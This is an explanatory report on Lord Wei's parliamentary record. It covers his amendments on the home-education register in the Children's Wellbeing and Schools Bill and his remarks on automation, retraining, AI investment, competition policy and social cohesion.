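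### Where AI came into the debate

Peers debated amendment 502YQ together with amendments on educational technology, and several discussed AI, according to Westminster Brief. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, wanted suppliers to label products that contain AI and looked forward to every child having a classroom assistant "in technology form". Another peer complained that Microsoft had opened its AI assistant, Copilot, to 13-year-olds without publishing any assessment of the effect on children. Baroness Spielman, a former head of the schools inspectorate, worried that pupils who let AI write their essays would learn nothing. Storey admitted that he had praised a speech drafted by his intern before learning that AI had written it.

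Wei said that peers had talked a lot about technology providers and that he wanted to turn to the data government collects. He feared behavioural profiles but did not say who or what would compile them, and an official can keep such a profile on paper. His ban would presumably have covered automated profiling too, but he did not make that argument.

Wei said more about technology in education in earlier speeches, though still not about AI. In June 2022 he suggested making registration voluntary and running it through Oak National Academy, the online school set up by the government. Families who signed up might get help with exam fees, and predicted grades if exams were cancelled, as they were during the pandemic. He said Oak could supply "amazing data" if parents agreed to have it analysed. Predicting a child's grades from months of online lessons takes far more information than a name and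 address, so his objection in 2025 was mainly to collecting children's data without consent.

He was also unsure about screens. In the same debate he cited the education researcher John Hattie's view that children learn best when the teacher knows them well, sets work of the right difficulty and gives good feedback. Wei said that home education offered all of this and that televisions and screens were "very bad" for learning. Three years later he described online schools as the fastest-growing part of education and proposed accepting enrolment in one as evidence of good teaching. Companies that sell AI tutors also promise work of the right difficulty and quick feedback, but Wei did not discuss them in that speech.

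Wei's speech on pupils' mental health in February 2024 was about getting children out of schools that make them ill. He said many families see home education as their only lawful escape, and he asked for clearer ways out of school, including temporary respite, and for trained support for children at home. He did not mention technology or the skills children will need for work. Amendment 423, in 2025, would have let parents count mentoring and work in a trade towards a child's education. Blake replied that practical learning could already count if it was suitable.

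### From report stage to the Act

By report stage, when the Lords considers a bill again after detailed scrutiny, the government had made some concessions. The Christian Institute reported in *Govt pares back home-ed register bureaucracy from Children and Schools Bill* that peers had backed government amendments removing the duty to record how much time a child spent learning from each parent. The institute had campaigned against the original plan.

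Wei tabled more than a dozen amendments for the debate on 28 January 2026. His tone had softened since May, when he urged the House to amend the bill radically or kill it. According to the UK Parliament record reproduced by Westminster Brief, he acknowledged where ministers had listened and said his concern was how the state acts, not whether it may act. His own front bench still disagreed with him about the register. In Parallel Parliament's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate* (2026), the front-bench spokesperson reminded him that the last Conservative government had also proposed a register. The spokesperson did call one of his amendments "a very constructive way forward", even if it did not need to be in the law.

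The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. The next day the Department for Education (2026) told parents that the measures would help councils identify all children not in school "when implemented". The home education charity Education Otherwise also told families, in its *Children’s WellBeing and Schools Bill Update*, that the measures were not yet in force. The register will also cover Wales, according to the Welsh Government's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 and elective home education*.

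Ministers promised to consult on the detailed regulations before putting almost all of them to a vote in Parliament. The regulations on the register will decide which optional details councils must record, including the protected characteristics Wei objected to. UK Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 Work packageable things* lists one set of regulations under the Act, about establishing schools, and none about the register.

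## Jobs, social cohesion and civil society under advanced AI

Wei has said much less about work than about schooling. He has come closest to discussing AI and jobs in a written question about automation in April 2017, but the parliamentary session ended before ministers answered it. He mentioned AI in a speech on science policy in June 2023 and in two questions to the technology secretary in November 2024, but those were about investment, computing power and visas. His ideas on retraining, monopolies and local communities come from speeches on the pandemic, national security, Brexit and Hong Kong.

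Parallel Parliament's list of Lord Wei's speeches from July 2022 to January 2025 includes no debates on AI, and neither does UK Parliament's record of six later sessions from May 2025 to January 2026. Both also lack any King's Speech debate, in which peers spend several days discussing the government's plans for a new parliamentary session. In 2026, one of those days, 19 May, covered education, culture, technology and energy security (Hansard, 2026). Wei was not among the 21 speakers UK Parliament lists for the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. He also did not speak in the Lords debates on AI risk on 8 and 29 January 2026 or on the oral question of 3 February 2026, but his absence does not indicate his views. Neither list includes a debate on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far surpass the best human minds across nearly all tasks, so his opinion of it is unknown.

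### Automation and retraining

In his 2017 question, Wei cited "the impact on jobs of increasing automation" and asked what the government was doing to assess the new types of work that might arise, stimulate new businesses and encourage firms to adjust their training. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Prior of Brampton, a business minister, replied on 27 April that there had been no time to respond before the session ended and that ministers would write to Wei directly.

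In his question, Wei assumed that automation would affect jobs and asked how people could move into new ones. He did not ask what would happen to those who could not move, or who should support them. He did not return to the subject in his later written questions, which are listed up to March 2026.

By 2026 ministers had more to say about the first and last parts of his question. Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the Lords on 13 April that an AI and the Future of Work Unit was monitoring the labour market (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Its first assessment, published in January, found that hiring had been falling faster in occupations more exposed to AI, but that it was unclear whether AI was the cause. That caution was reasonable, because employers in those occupations might have cut recruitment for other reasons, such as high interest rates. The Chancellor also announced an AI Economics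 Institute to study the wider economy. In July the government promised to improve the skills of 10 million people and to spend £187 million on TechFirst, a digital skills programme (Hansard, *Employment*, 2026). A further £20 million would bring employers, unions and young people together to redesign jobs in the technology sector without removing the chance of promotion.

Wei made his own suggestion about retraining on 21 May 2020, in a debate on business and the pandemic. The furlough scheme was then paying up to 80% of the wages of people whose employers had no work for them. Wei asked whether it could help people into "the new jobs of the future", according to Hansard's *5 Lord Wei debates involving the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*. He suggested paying people "a little" to start imagining what that future might look like.

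This suits automation better than the pandemic in one way, because furlough kept workers attached to jobs that were supposed to come back, and a job taken over by a machine may not. But Wei did not say who would choose the training, or whether the small payment would add to furlough pay or replace it. If it replaced furlough pay, people with rent to pay and no savings could hardly have taken part.

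He made a related suggestion on 22 April 2021, during a debate on the government's review of security and foreign policy. He asked whether people should have both digital and physical work skills, so that they could still earn a living if one kind of workplace shut down (Hansard, *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy*, 2021). An accountant might also learn to fit kitchens, for example. Wei was thinking of pandemics, cyberattacks and drones, but a physical skill would also help someone who lost a desk job to AI. The government's plans for 2026, by contrast, put most of the emphasis on digital skills. The drawback of Wei's suggestion is that a skilled trade can take years to learn, and people who never practise it will lose much of what they learned.

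### AI as an industry to back

On 7 June 2023, Wei spoke about a Science and Technology Committee report on the Conservative government's ambition to make Britain a "science and technology superpower" by 2030. He had joined the committee about halfway through its inquiry. The committee's chair, Baroness Brown of Cambridge, told the Grand Committee that the slogan was vague and that Britain could not lead the world in everything (Hansard, 2023). She compared the government's £1 billion for semiconductors with about $52 billion in the United States.

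Wei agreed with most of the report but thought it could have covered how a small country competes in more detail. In *Science and Technology Superpower*, the text he later put on his website, Wei (2023) listed Britain's disadvantages as a small domestic market, limited access to capital, and too little talent and commercial expertise. His answer was to "pick our battles". He named artificial intelligence and machine learning first, followed by space and satellites, financial technology, nuclear and renewable energy, batteries, precision medicine and the life sciences.

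Wei's list is long for a country that is supposed to be choosing its battles, and Brown had already asked whether Britain was spreading itself too thinly. Wei gave no reason for including AI and did not say which part of the AI business Britain could win. Designing chips, training large models and selling software to hospitals need very different amounts of money.

He said the government should attract foreign capital and match it with British money, buy from innovative firms, and train regulators and policymakers in science. It should also make more use of regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision. His model was the Vaccine Taskforce led by Kate Bingham, and he asked the minister what the government was doing to build on its success.

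The taskforce ordered several vaccines before anyone knew which would work. A department could similarly pay a few small suppliers to build rival AI systems and then buy the best. Success would be harder to measure than in vaccine trials, which counted how many people fell ill. A department buying AI to handle benefit claims, for example, would first have to decide how much a wrong refusal matters compared with a faster answer. Wei ended the speech with a verse from Zechariah and the hope that Britain would keep its "plucky spirit".

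In this speech, founders, investors and skilled staff gain from AI first. The public gains later, through growth and the taxes that pay for research and education. Wei thought an ageing population would make both harder to fund. He wanted firms to become global without moving their base abroad, because otherwise much of the benefit would leave with them. Even a firm that stays may have foreign owners. Google DeepMind, for example, employs researchers in London, but its profits belong to Google's parent company. Wei did not discuss how the gains might reach people outside the industry, or what would happen to workers replaced by the new products. He was also an adviser to venture capital, so he was not neutral about investment.

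### Two questions to Peter Kyle

On 5 November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology secretary, gave evidence to the Science and Technology Committee. Wei asked two of the 28 numbered questions in its *Corrected oral evidence* (2024). He first asked whether there was any plan to replace the £1.3 billion of technology and AI projects that the new government had cancelled, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, leaving aside the politics of whether the money had existed.

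Kyle insisted on discussing the cancellation. He said the Treasury had never allocated any money, so there had been nothing to cut. He said his alternatives had been to take the £1.3 billion from the rest of his budget, keep talking about projects that would never happen, or look for new money that was not there. He was now working out how much computing power the country needed, and promised that his plans would be fully costed and funded. He did not tell Wei whether Edinburgh would get its machine.

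A public supercomputer affects who can take part in AI, because it lets university researchers and small companies run experiments they could not afford on their own. Kyle told the committee that investors had recently committed £24.3 billion to AI in Britain, much of it for data centres. But private data centres serve customers who can pay.

Wei's second question was whether Kyle would press the Home Office to compete for top talent and admit more scientists. The Financial Times had reported that a forthcoming AI plan would call for cheaper visas for people with AI expertise. Kyle answered that Britain had issued about 8,000 Global Talent visas in the year to June 2024, 16% more than the year before, and that he did not think people were being put off. Brown told him that universities and small companies said the opposite. Kyle replied that this was a matter for the Home Office.

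His figures are inconclusive. A 16% rise means roughly 1,100 more visas, but the count of visas issued covers every field, not only AI, and leaves out scientists who went elsewhere because of the fees.

Wei was partly speaking for the committee, which had written to the previous government several times about visa costs, but the visa question also matches his own record. Hansard shows that in May 2014 he asked for easier visas for managers and Mandarin speakers from Chinese companies, arguing that foreign investment would create local jobs. In 2024 he asked about bringing experts into Britain but not about training people already there. Other members raised bias in algorithms and the danger of losing control of AI, and he did not follow up on either.

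### Large companies and small ones

Wei has worried for some time that large companies will keep the benefits of technology for themselves. In a Lords debate on 24 May 2018 about a committee report on competition and state aid after Brexit, he complained that European cases against technology companies came years too late and ended in fines that were small relative to the companies' turnover. He also said that some large firms deliberately bought and closed young competitors in deals just below the size that would attract the authorities' attention, according to Hansard.

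If a regulator examines a takeover only when the target has sales of more than £70 million a year, a large company can buy a promising rival with sales of £5 million and shut it down without review. This gap in oversight may be especially wide in AI, where a start-up can have valuable staff and research long before it has many customers. Wei's argument applies to AI with little adjustment, though he did not mention it.

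Wei wanted the Competition and Markets Authority to have more money and a well-known lead prosecutor. He also proposed a second body, a Procurements and Markets Authority, to approve state aid quickly, check that government bought fairly, and tackle large organisations that mistreated their suppliers. It would also open public contracts to start-ups and social organisations. This is the clearest economic role he has given civil society since the Big Society. A social enterprise that teaches unemployed people to use new software could, for example, apply for a small council grant without months of paperwork. Wei declared that he had been involved with organisations that bid for such money, and said that others had not thought it worth the trouble.

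The committee's report had favoured keeping the existing limits on state aid, to stop regions from outbidding one another with subsidies. Wei understood the concern but wanted the caps raised. Higher caps would help small social enterprises, but they would also let councils offer more to large companies, which have better lawyers and can threaten to build their data centres elsewhere. Simplifying the procedure only for small grants would have addressed most of his complaint.

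### Communities and local reformers

In his speech of May 2020, Wei cited Frontline.live as an example of what a small group can do. The website, set up within weeks, connected people who needed protective equipment with suppliers. He wanted more "trusted hubs" of this kind so that the country would not depend entirely on government purchasing. To prevent fraud, he suggested blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can secretly alter. It would show who had promised what and when, but someone would still have to check the quality of the equipment.

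In a speech in April 2021, Wei also asked how communities would cope if an attack cut off the internet, power or supplies. He wanted the government to give guidance to civil servants, leaders and the public, but did not describe a role for any particular kind of charity. A local group might, for example, keep a paper list of neighbours who depend on electrical medical equipment and agree who will visit them. Such groups would matter more if services moved online, which Wei also recommended in the speech. He wanted health care to move from large hospitals to high streets and homes, using the latest technology. That would leave enemies fewer obvious targets, but it would make patients more dependent on an internet connection that an attack could cut off.

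His fullest remarks on social cohesion came on 24 October 2019, in a debate on the protests in Hong Kong, where his family comes from. Hansard records him arguing that the unrest was part of a worldwide trend, in which the internet, economic pressures and politics were making disagreement harder to contain. He said young people and workers had suffered two decades of falling real wages and rising housing costs, and he also blamed "increasing monopolies of land, technology and talent". He did not think democracy in its current form was a complete answer, because minorities that lose a vote no longer accept the result quietly. He preferred to ask people what they thought would work and to allocate money accordingly, an idea related to his later interest in swarms and prediction markets. This approach might find better policies, but people who lose their jobs under a policy that works will still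 have reason to protest.

In the meantime, Lord Wei said, those with land, money and influence should act locally and listen to the protesters. He praised a Hong Kong developer that had given the government 3 million square feet (about 28 hectares) of land for affordable housing, and mentioned his own involvement in the Bristol Housing Festival. He cited Cadbury, Shaftesbury and John Spedan Lewis as British precedents, and thought the country might have had a bloody revolution without them.

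Lewis's example is the most useful of the three for thinking about AI. He handed his department stores to a trust for the benefit of their employees, who share in the profits. If a company owned this way installs software that saves £1 million a year, some of the saving can go to the staff instead of outside shareholders. The arrangement does less for employees whom the software replaces, since they stop sharing in the profits when they leave, and nothing for people who work elsewhere. Wei did not connect Lewis's example to automation himself.

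Shaftesbury, a Victorian earl, fits the argument less well. He supported many charities, but much of his work for factory workers was in Parliament, where he campaigned for laws to limit their hours.
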